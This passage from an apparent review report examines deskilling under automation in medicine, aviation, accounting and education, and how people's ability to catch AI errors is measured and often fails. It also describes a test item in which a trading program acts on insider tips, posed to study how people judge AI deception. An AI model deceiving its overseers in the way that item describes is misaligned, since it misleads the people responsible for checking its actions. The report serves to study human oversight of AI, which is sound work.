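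Critics also point to the secondary outcomes. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, doubt that the doctors lost skill, because neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weak. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about a fifth, almost exactly the same proportion as the detection rate. The fall missed statistical significance (p = 0.071) because the number varies so much between patients. The second point is stronger, since the number of advanced adenomas per examination stayed almost the same, at 0.062 before and 0.063 after. Advanced adenomas are rare, with only about 50 in the first period, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. But if the doctors did miss more growths, they seem to have missed mostly the less dangerous ones.

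Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of ability. Osmani asks whether someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether the doctors had only changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation also suggests a change in habits, since they assume that regular use of AI leaves doctors less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for a mark might keep searching less widely without AI, yet still be able to search properly if reminded. Nobody reminded the Polish doctors, so the study cannot show whether they had lost ability or only changed their habits.

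In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a more benign explanation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this skill reallocation, and argue that it becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve what doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. This may prove right in the long run, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at anything else. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for rigorous trials to establish whether the effect is real.

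### Norway and Japan

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI was introduced, while they used it, and after it was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Each doctor aimed to do at least 100 examinations in each phase. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Norway's quality registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

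| | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79 to 1.34) |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it but made no clear difference to the experienced ones. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. Of the six experienced doctors, three had improved and three had declined. The interval for the experienced group is consistent with a modest decline, but not with one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. This comparison is rough because the Norwegian measure excludes the smallest polyps, which may be the ones a slightly less attentive doctor misses first.

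Pedersen and colleagues, who share a co-author with the Polish team, suggest that both results may be right. In Poland the doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations. In Norway they no longer had it. Any harmful effect might therefore last only as long as the exposure does, which would make it more like a habit than a lost ability. But the Norwegian doctors also did many unaided examinations in the last phase, so those who had lost some skill could have regained it during that phase, and an average over the whole phase would hide a decline in the first two weeks. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, and for them nearly a year and a half passed between the first phase and the last, so ordinary progress could have masked a loss.

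Evidence from Japan fits less well with the idea that continued exposure to AI erodes doctors' skill. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a single centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 patients examined with AI with the same number examined without it. Over three years, doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25% got better at unaided examinations, while the others changed little. The study was not randomised, and the doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), found the result reassuring but pointed out that developers of the AI system were on the research team.

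The Japanese data also show the risk of relying on one measure. According to a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), doctors in the rooms without AI found significantly more of the larger and more advanced growths, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter attributes this to the AI drawing doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of serious ones. This is not evidence of deskilling, because it concerns what doctors do while the AI is on. But a detection rate counts a harmless 3 mm adenoma and a dangerous one alike, so a doctor's rate can hold steady while the search for the dangerous ones gets worse.

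In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation. That seems about right, though perhaps a little generous now that the Norwegian and Japanese studies have not found the same result. The Polish doctors did find fewer adenomas, but it is uncertain how much of the drop was due to AI and whether any of it reflected lost skill.

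### Pilots without the flight computer

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors, and on a typical flight it now does most of what they used to do. The autopilot moves the controls, a flight director calculates which way to steer, and a flight management computer follows the route. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and took these systems away one after another. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours, but most had never used the airport they flew into, Memphis. A second pilot did the routine jobs they delegated but, unlike a real copilot, did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

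To test how well pilots scanned the instruments and handled the controls, Casner and colleagues had them fly with full automation, then by hand with steering guidance from the flight director, and then by hand without it. They counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed or 300 feet from the assigned altitude, or went well off course. During the arrival, pilots missed 8% of their speed assignments with full automation, 23% by hand with the flight director, and 15% by hand without it. For altitude, the figures were 2%, 10% and 10%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Pilots did worst at controlling speed during a missed approach, when a pilot breaks off a landing and climbs away. In one of the two manual conditions, they strayed on 12 of 32 speed assignments. Casner and colleagues judged these skills rusty but largely intact, even though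 only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all the automation off.

Navigation went much worse. Without the flight management computer, the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and a paper chart, which all of them had learned in training and none had practised recently. They still knew how the equipment worked, since 15 of the 16 could tune a beacon and 15 could fly to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing, three went below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without an error.

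The researchers also introduced three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots about them. In one, a pilot's altimeter lagged behind the true altitude while the other altimeters worked. In another, the heading indicator was off. In the last, every airspeed reading was wrong.

| | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | Faulty airspeed readings |
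|---|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked the other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Worked out the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

The pilots noticed that something was wrong in 47 of 48 cases, but many did not look across the cockpit at a working instrument. All five who never checked the other altimeter drifted off their altitude. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

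These tasks mix the two kinds of competence. Handling the controls takes only task competence. Keeping track of the aircraft's position is part of navigating by hand, but a pilot also needs it to notice that the flight computer is taking the plane the wrong way. Recognising and diagnosing a false reading is mostly supervisory, because the pilot has to doubt what a system displays, find evidence that would expose the error, and interpret it. The pilots did well at the first step and badly at the second. However, the errors were in the instruments, and Casner and colleagues did not test whether pilots would notice a mistake by the autopilot or the flight computer.

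The experiment belongs in the first row of the table of comparisons. It had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it shows what these pilots could do unaided but not how much skill they had lost. The case for loss rests partly on their training and partly on a 1971 study by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which Casner and colleagues took as their starting point. Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for procedures and ability to keep track of the flight deteriorated. Rules on how recently a pilot must have flown reflect that difference. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern, which makes disuse a plausible explanation. But they had been flying all along, so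 their skills may have declined for other reasons, or they may never have been much better at reading a chart under pressure.

How pilots use the time that automation frees may also matter. Every couple of minutes, a researcher asked them whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported thinking about something else 20% of the time with full automation, and 7% when flying by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer is flying lose the ability to follow it themselves. The study had only 16 pilots and a single session, so it is just as possible that some people are more easily distracted and fly less carefully for that reason.

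### An accounting firm switches off its software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) studied an accounting firm that had relied for years on software for fixed assets, the buildings and equipment whose cost a company spreads over their useful life. After the firm gave up the software, its staff found that they could not complete the work without it, which caused major problems for clients, according to iTnews' *AI and skillsets*.

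The managers discontinued the software for their own reasons, not as a test, and this revealed the loss of skill. An earlier paper on what appears to be the same case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), calls this latent deskilling because it stays hidden while the system is running. The case is more realistic than any simulator, since the staff were doing their real jobs. But it is harder to interpret, because there were no scores from before or after and no second firm for comparison. Some of the disruption must also have come from losing a tool and having to change procedures, which would have troubled even accountants who had kept up their skills.

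Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the firm's accounting manager thought complacency had caught his team off guard, though he still considered the software highly beneficial. Complacency may well have started the problem, but by then the accountants could not do the work even when they paid attention. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe how complacency weakened the staff's awareness of what they were doing, their upkeep of their own competence and their assessment of the software's output. Assessing output is close to supervisory competence, so the firm may have been losing both abilities at once. Only the loss of task competence became obvious once the software was gone, because the staff suddenly had to do the work themselves.

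### Good practice, worse exams

All of these people had learned their work before the automation arrived, or at least had trained for it. With learners, researchers can often more easily find a comparison group that has never had the system, and they can assign access at random. Bastani and colleagues (2025) did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. In mathematics practice sessions, some students could use a chatbot much like ChatGPT, some could use a version designed as a tutor, and the rest had only their books and notes. All of them then took an exam without AI.

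Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems and 17% worse on the exam. The study assigned classes at random, so it is much easier to attribute the lower marks to the chatbot than to attribute the drop in Poland to AI. But the students were practising material they had only just met, so they had little ability to lose, and the result is evidence of never-skilling. A randomised trial with programmers learning a new software library used a similar design.

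The tutor version gave hints written by teachers and withheld the full answer. Students who used it did 127% better in practice than students who worked without AI, but scored about the same on the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have badly overestimated what either group of AI users could do alone.

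## How is supervisory competence measured?

Suppose the accountant's firm wants to know which of its reviewers can catch the software's mistakes. It collects 200 finished reports, 100 with a known error and 100 without, and asks each reviewer to approve or reject every one. One reviewer rejects every report, so she catches all 100 errors but also rejects the 100 reports without errors.

A tester needs to measure both a reviewer's *hit rate*, the share of wrong outputs the reviewer rejects, and their *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct outputs they reject. The hit rate alone is not enough because a reviewer can reach 100% by rejecting everything, which also raises the false-alarm rate to 100%.

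Using two numbers makes it harder to compare reviewers, because the share of errors caught and the false-alarm rate both rise as a reviewer becomes more suspicious. Suppose one reviewer catches 50% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, and another catches 79% with a false-alarm rate of 20%. Signal detection theory provides a way to compare them, and by that method they are equally good.

### From two rates to one score

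The theory assumes that each report arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong reports arouse more on average, but the amount varies, so some wrong reports look fine and some correct ones look odd. On a graph, the correct reports form one bell curve and the wrong reports form another, further to the right and partly overlapping the first. The reviewer rejects any report that arouses more suspicion than some threshold. *Sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely a curve spreads). Nobody can observe suspicion directly, but a tester can work out the distance from the two rates:

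d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. That percentage of the area under the curve lies to the left of the position. Half of the area lies to the left of the centre, so z(50%) is 0. 5% lies to the left of −1.645, so z(5%) is −1.645.

The first reviewer therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. For the second, z(79%) is about 0.81 and z(20%) is about −0.84, so her d′ is almost the same, at about 1.65. She catches more errors only because she is more willing to reject reports. Someone who rejects reports at random has equal hit and false-alarm rates, and so a d′ of zero.

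The formula can't be used with scores of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite, and short tests often produce such scores. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual correction, which adds a half to the number of rejections and one to the number of cases. A reviewer who catches 10 errors out of 10 then gets 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. Peh and colleagues work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI.

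They also give a rule for where a reviewer should put the threshold. In simplified form, she should reject a report if it looks at least this many times more typical of a wrong report than of a correct one:

(correct reports ÷ wrong reports) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If one report in 20 is wrong and a missed error is as bad as a false alarm, a reviewer should reject a report only when what she sees is at least 19 times as likely in a wrong report as in a correct one. She should therefore approve a report that looks only slightly odd. If a missed error is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1, and she should reject any report that looks more like a wrong one than a correct one. Peh and colleagues treat over-reliance on AI as a badly placed threshold, where the reviewer demands too much evidence before rejecting something. A low d′ is a different problem,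 in which wrong and correct reports look much the same to her. A skilled reviewer who only skims the reports will also have a low d′, so the score alone cannot show whether she has lost the ability or isn't using it.

### Separating the reviewers from their tools

Reviewers often use an automated checker, such as a program that scans code for faults, so a high score may reflect the quality of the checker rather than the skill of the reviewers. Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the checker. The numbers in their worked example come from a simulation with parameters chosen for illustration, not from real reviewers.

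| | Hit rate at a 5% false-alarm rate | d′ | d′ squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without training in this task | 12.6% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Trained reviewers without the checker | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Trained reviewers with the checker | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |

The tester can use the last column, the square of d′, to work out how much each source of evidence contributes. Suppose a reviewer takes four independent, equally good looks at a report and averages her impressions. This halves the random variation, so d′ doubles and its square quadruples. The square of d′ therefore grows in proportion to the amount of evidence, and the contributions of independent sources can be added. In the example, the checker contributes 8.96 − 2.71, or 6.25. The people contribute the remaining 2.71, of which 0.25 comes from what anyone could see and 2.46 from trained expertise.

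By the same arithmetic, the reviewers would need a d′ of 2.926 to catch 90% of errors without the checker at the same false-alarm rate. That corresponds to about 3.4 times the expertise they have.

These sums assume that the two bell curves have the same width and that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. The second assumption fails if, for example, both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A tester can check for this by scoring the checker alone on the same cases. If the assumptions hold, the checker's d′ squared should match the amount it adds to the reviewers' d′ squared. If it adds less, the reviewers may be deferring to it, or the two may be using overlapping evidence. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" will also add less, because it leaves out detail. If it adds more, the reviewers and checker work better together than the simple model predicts.

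Gan and Gan also ask the tester to specify the kind of error in advance and to use new cases with independently established correct answers. They recommend timing the reviewers if late answers would be useless, because d′ does not measure speed.

### How precise is the score?

In Gan and Gan's example, a test with 100 wrong and 100 correct cases still leaves a standard error of about 0.25 in d′. Most of that uncertainty comes from the correct cases, because a reviewer with a 5% false-alarm rate produces only about five false alarms in 100. Raising the number of correct cases to 400 reduces the standard error to 0.16.

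This makes deskilling hard to detect in one person. Suppose a reviewer takes the 200-case test before her firm adopts the software and a similar test two years later. Both scores are uncertain, so her d′ would have to fall by about 0.7 before the tester could be reasonably sure that the drop wasn't chance. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that is a drop from catching half of the errors to catching a quarter. To detect smaller losses, a tester would need longer tests, repeated tests or the pooled scores of many reviewers.

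The assumption that the two curves have the same width can also be wrong. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested it with 31 airport security officers, who looked for weapons and other prohibited items in 128 images, half of which contained one. The officers decided as they normally would in one condition and were told to reject bags more readily in the other. Their ability had not changed, so d′ should have stayed the same, but it fell. A likely explanation is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which widens the curve for bags that contain one.

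Sterchi and colleagues recommend also calculating a version of the score that allows for the difference:

dₐ = √(2 ÷ (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the width of the curve for correct cases divided by the width of the curve for wrong ones. If s is 1, dₐ equals d′. In a second experiment, with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5. With that value, a reviewer who catches 50% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate would catch about 66% at a 20% false-alarm rate. Her d′ would fall from 1.64 to 1.24 even though she had only become more suspicious.

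AI errors probably vary in difficulty too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another. So if a firm warns its reviewers about the software between two tests, a lower d′ on the second may not mean they have lost skill. The tester can estimate s directly by asking reviewers how sure they are of each decision and using their answers to calculate the rates at several thresholds.

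### Planting errors

In ordinary work, there is no list of the errors a reviewer should have caught. Real errors may be rare, and if everyone misses one, nobody records it. Seeded errors avoid this problem because the tester knows where they are.

Many airports use a system called *threat image projection* every day. The software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average hit rate of 88% at the airport studied. Because of European rules, many airports give extra training to officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum, and those officers must pass a test before they return to screening. But the official measure is only a hit rate, so an officer could improve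 it by sending more harmless bags for a search by hand.

Software engineers also plant faults, often to test their tests rather than people. They make a small change to a working program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and see whether any automatic test fails. Gan and Gan suggest testing people who review AI-generated research in a similar way, by planting a sign error or an unsuitable statistical test in an analysis that someone has already verified.

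Getting an AI system to make a deliberate mistake can be difficult. When Peh and colleagues instructed a model to state a falsehood about the material in front of the candidate, it refused in all five attempts and sometimes explained why, which would have given the planted error away. They now have a program insert the error after the model replies. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that a candidate who distrusts everything loses marks. The tester also has to take away other AI tools, because a candidate could use one to pass without checking anything. When Peh and colleagues gave the model a flawed draft together with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

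A planted error has to look like a real one. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 security officers to rate 600 projected images from an airport's records. After a correction for how the researchers had chosen the images, about a third looked unrealistic in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through others, and some weapons lay where no attacker would hide them. An officer who learns to spot such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. For judging individual officers, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends a large, representative collection of planted threats and enough results for each officer to support statistical analysis.

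A more basic limit is that seeded errors test only the kinds of error someone thought to plant. If the accountant's firm plants misbooked loan payments, it will learn how well she catches those, but little about whether she would notice a missing electricity bill.

Planting errors can even widen that gap. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for two rare letters, T and O, among many similar ones. When the researchers added trials that always contained one of the two letters, the students got better at finding that letter in the ordinary trials, but no better at finding the other. Searching for letters is very different from reviewing financial reports, but if reviewers behave the same way, their score on planted errors will rise but they will get no better at finding other errors.

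People miss more targets when targets are rare, a well-established effect that Becker and colleagues were trying to counter. A test in which half of the reports are wrong may therefore overstate how well a reviewer would do in her usual work, where perhaps one report in a hundred is wrong.

### Accuracy when the AI is wrong

In many studies, people answer a question themselves with the AI's answer as advice, instead of accepting or rejecting an output. Researchers often report how many answers were right overall, but that number can rise while people get worse at correcting the AI.

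Suppose an AI system answers 80 questions out of 100 correctly (the numbers are invented).

| | Without the AI's answers | With the AI's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Person correct where the AI is right | 60 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Person correct where the AI is wrong | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Person correct overall | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The person's overall accuracy has improved by 10 points, but they now correct only 4 of the AI's errors instead of 10. The solution is to report accuracy separately for the questions the AI got right and the questions it got wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, define the two figures as

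q₁ = the probability that the person is correct, given that the AI is right

q₀ = the probability that the person is correct, given that the AI is wrong

For supervision, q₀ is more informative than q₁ because it covers the questions the AI gets wrong, which are the only ones where a person can improve on its answers. But q₁ matters too, since someone who always contradicts the AI will overturn its correct answers.

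When people can only accept or reject the AI's answer, q₀ equals the hit rate and q₁ equals 100% minus the false-alarm rate. When people write their own answers, q₀ can be lower than the hit rate, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer but replace it with another wrong one.

Some studies define "hit rate" and "false-alarm rate" differently from this report. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" for the share of correct AI advice that people accept and "false-alarm rate" for the share of incorrect advice they accept. A high false-alarm rate therefore means too much trust in that paper but too much suspicion in this report, although d′ is the same under either convention when calculated on the same cases. The paper also counts only cases in which the person at first disagreed with the AI, so its rates are not directly comparable with rates for all outputs.

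### Three tests

None of these scores can show by itself whether a reviewer has lost task competence, lost supervisory competence or stopped paying attention. Three tests together can come close:

- In the *solo test*, the reviewer does the task without the system.
- In the *announced test*, she judges a set of outputs after hearing that some of them are wrong. She has plenty of time and doesn't see any automatic checker's verdict.
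- In the *unannounced test*, errors of the same kinds turn up in her ordinary work without warning.

Comparing the solo test with the announced test distinguishes task competence from supervisory competence. The difference between the announced and unannounced tests shows whether a failure comes from a lack of ability or a lapse of attention.

| Solo test | Announced test | Unannounced test | Most likely explanation |
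|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | She has both competences and uses them |
| Poor | Good | Good | She lacks task competence but can still supervise |
| Good | Poor | Poor | She can do the work but cannot recognise the system's errors |
| Good or poor | Good | Poor | She can recognise the errors but isn't looking for them |
| Poor | Poor | Poor | She lacks both competences |

Even then, a poor result is evidence of deskilling only if she did better before the system arrived.

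The unannounced test should come first, because a reviewer who has just heard about planted errors will be looking for them. The tests should also use different examples of equal difficulty, so that she can't remember the answers. The tester should count false alarms in both the announced and the unannounced test. A warning makes people more suspicious, which raises the hit rate even if they don't examine the reports more closely.

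An experiment on code review, reported in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), shows how informative the last two tests can be. Developers reviewed code without knowing that it contained a security flaw. The flaw was either a vulnerability to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary input field, or a failure to check whether a quantity entered by a user made sense. The researchers then told developers who had missed the flaw that there was one and asked them to look again. After the warning, the odds of finding the flaw were six times as high for SQL injection as for the unchecked quantity.

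Many of the developers who had missed the SQL injection could therefore recognise it but had not been looking for it. Some of those who reviewed the code with the unchecked quantity also found the flaw once they knew to look, and one explained that "in the second review I was actively looking for security flaws". But a substantial number still could not find it. They may never have learned to recognise that kind of flaw, or it may have been too well hidden. Testing experts on the same code would help to decide between these explanations.

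In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment with 150 participants and asked some of them at the start to focus on security. Those reviewers were eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability as reviewers who were not asked. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve the result, even when the researchers had tailored it to the flaws in the code. This suggests that many of the reviewers already knew what to look for and only needed to be asked to look.

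A poor score on the announced test doesn't always mean the reviewer lacks skill, either. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, point out that a badly designed interface or too little time can keep a person from noticing the cues they need. If the accountant's screen shows only monthly totals, she cannot see the misbooked payment. The tester can give her the full ledger and see whether her score improves.

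### Why easier measures mislead

All of this takes effort, and organisations have other figures that are easier to get. One is the override rate, the share of the system's outputs that a reviewer rejects or changes. It doesn't show whether the reviewer rejects the right ones. Suppose 5% of the software's reports are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those, and another rejects every twentieth report without reading any. Both have an override rate of 5%, but the second catches only about one error in 20. Changes in the rate over time are also ambiguous. If it falls from 5% to 2%, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking the reports.

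Counting approvals is a poor way to measure supervisory competence, because a reviewer who approves every report without reading it will have the most approvals and the shortest time per report. Gan and Gan argue that human expertise is valuable because it improves detection, not because a person has approved the result.

Records of activity seem more promising because they show whether a reviewer opened the file, ran a test or asked a question, but they can miss whether those actions were effective. *Looks Fine to Me* calls such actions *behavioural oversight* and distinguishes them from *effective oversight*, finding and fixing the planted defect. In one of its tasks, an AI agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance wouldn't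 be zero. A simple activity log would record either check as one test. Measuring activity might also undervalue thinking, since participants spent a smaller share of their time typing on the tasks where they fixed a silent defect than on those where they didn't.

Asking reviewers how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, because someone who misses an error sees no reason for doubt. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to fix a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only for comparing one person's tasks. A participant who rated herself higher than usual had generally spent longer on the task and was more likely to have caught the defect. Participants who rated themselves highly on every task had generally not checked more than the others.

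## How well do people catch AI errors while they are using it?

People who use AI miss many of its errors, including some they would have avoided by working alone. How many they miss depends heavily on the task and on how the AI presents its answer. In several experiments, people did better with AI where it was right and worse where it was wrong, so the harm was hard to see in their overall accuracy.

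### The same overall score with fewer corrections

The largest collection of data comes from Shi and colleagues, who studied the kinds of judgement that overseeing AI requires. They recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions from eight datasets. Some questions asked whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse because it was dangerous. Others asked whether an AI's message was deceptive, or which answers to a question about another culture were true. Three people answered each question without AI, three with one kind of AI assistance, and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgements. The researchers took the most common answer in each group of three as the group's answer.

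In the first kind of assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed up to three possible answers with a short argument for each. The answers appeared in random order, and people could not see which one the model preferred. In the second, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. It then combined everything into a final answer for the person to review.

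| Accuracy of the groups, alone → assisted | List of answers (Sonnet) | Smaller questions (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |
| Questions the model got wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Questions the model got right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

Overall accuracy hardly moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet got 34.7% of the questions wrong and 65.3% right, so the change with the list of answers was

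0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ −5.6 + 4.8 = −0.8 points

Gemini got 36.6% wrong, and the same sum gives −5.3 + 7.3, or a gain of 2 points.

The losses look larger when counted in questions. Sonnet got about 1,370 questions wrong. Groups working alone answered about 500 of those correctly, while groups with the list answered only about 280. If people are there to catch the model's errors, the groups with the list were over two-fifths less useful.

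Those corrections are hard to replace. Groups working without AI were slightly less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Choosing the right answer every time either Sonnet or the unaided group had it would give 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. With assisted groups, that maximum falls to about 72%. Nobody has a reliable way to reach either maximum. Shi and colleagues used a program to choose between the human and model answers in 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than always using the answers from whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

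Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational and do not identify causes. They collected data for the three conditions in separate online studies between July and August 2026, and their records do not confirm that participants were randomly assigned. Each method also used a different model, so we can't tell how much of the difference between the two columns comes from the method rather than the model.

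The phrase "the model got wrong" refers to the answer the model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice people saw. On the factual and cultural questions, the model working alone could search the web, but the assistant could not. The list of answers lowered accuracy on the factual questions by 26.3 points, perhaps because the assistant's suggestions were worse there. People working alone may also have looked things up, while those given a list of plausible answers may have seen less reason to. The instructions for most tasks did not say whether searching was allowed, and nobody recorded who searched.

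Without assistance, groups correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed dangerous robot plans. With assistance, they correctly judged 81.2% and 84.9%, but they also became more accurate on the safe plans. They may have become less suspicious of all plans without getting worse at telling dangerous plans from safe ones.

### How the assistance misled people

Giving people alternatives did little to protect them. When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer but the right one was also on the list, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time on the deception questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two AI replies a user had preferred. Choosing at random from three answers would have done better. The screen hid Sonnet's preference, so its arguments for the wrong answer had presumably persuaded them.

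Splitting the question into smaller ones was meant to keep people working on the uncertain parts, but few such parts remained. On the cultural questions, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed the work instead of sharing it.

Shi and colleagues examined some questions where assistance had changed people's answers. In one, a trading program bought shares after an insider's tips and told its manager that the tips were among the things it had considered. All three people working alone correctly judged that the message was not deceptive. The people with assistance saw a list of answers that included both verdicts, with the argument that the program was trying to "obscure the true basis for the trade". All three of them wrongly called the message deceptive, though they were less confident than those who had worked alone.

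People can also go wrong when the model is right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was a certain number of years after those of two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but people saw only the smaller questions leading to it, some with answers already filled in. The three people each started from a different fact that Gemini had supplied, and they gave three different wrong directors. Shi and colleagues chose such cases because they were striking, so the cases show how assistance can mislead people but not how often it does.

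### Programmers who checked and still missed the defect

*Looks Fine to Me* shows in more detail how checking fails, because it recorded what people did before they accepted the AI's work. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each asked an AI agent to write six short functions and had to run automatic checks before handing in each one. Blatant defects visibly failed these checks, while silent ones passed. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

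Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%), and they were highly confident in 79% of the cases they missed. Only one participant in twelve fixed the hardest defect, which was in a function that merged overlapping bookings for the same room. The agent's version also merged back-to-back bookings, so a class ending at ten and another starting at ten became one booking.

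The researchers traced how far each attempt got.

| Stage reached | Attempts | What happened in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or changed the agent's code | 71 | |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 | 23 made only general checks, and 2 fixed the defect by another route |
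| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 5 checked for a different problem |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 did not manage to fix it |

Most participants who missed a defect had done some checking. They reran the example supplied with the task or asked the agent to check its own code, but neither check was likely to reveal the problem. Of the 43 misses, 29 happened because the participant never tested a particular requirement, and only five because the participant misread evidence they had. So the weakest part of supervision in this study was producing evidence that would expose the error. In four other misses, participants saw that the code was wrong but lacked the skill or time to fix it, so these were not failures of supervision.

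The 29 cases could reflect a lack of ability or a lack of effort. One participant who found a defect had noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the function ignored capital letters, so they wrote a test that did. Others might not have thought of such a test however hard they tried. But another participant said the tasks felt low-stakes and not worth more effort. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. This difference suggests that effort mattered, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

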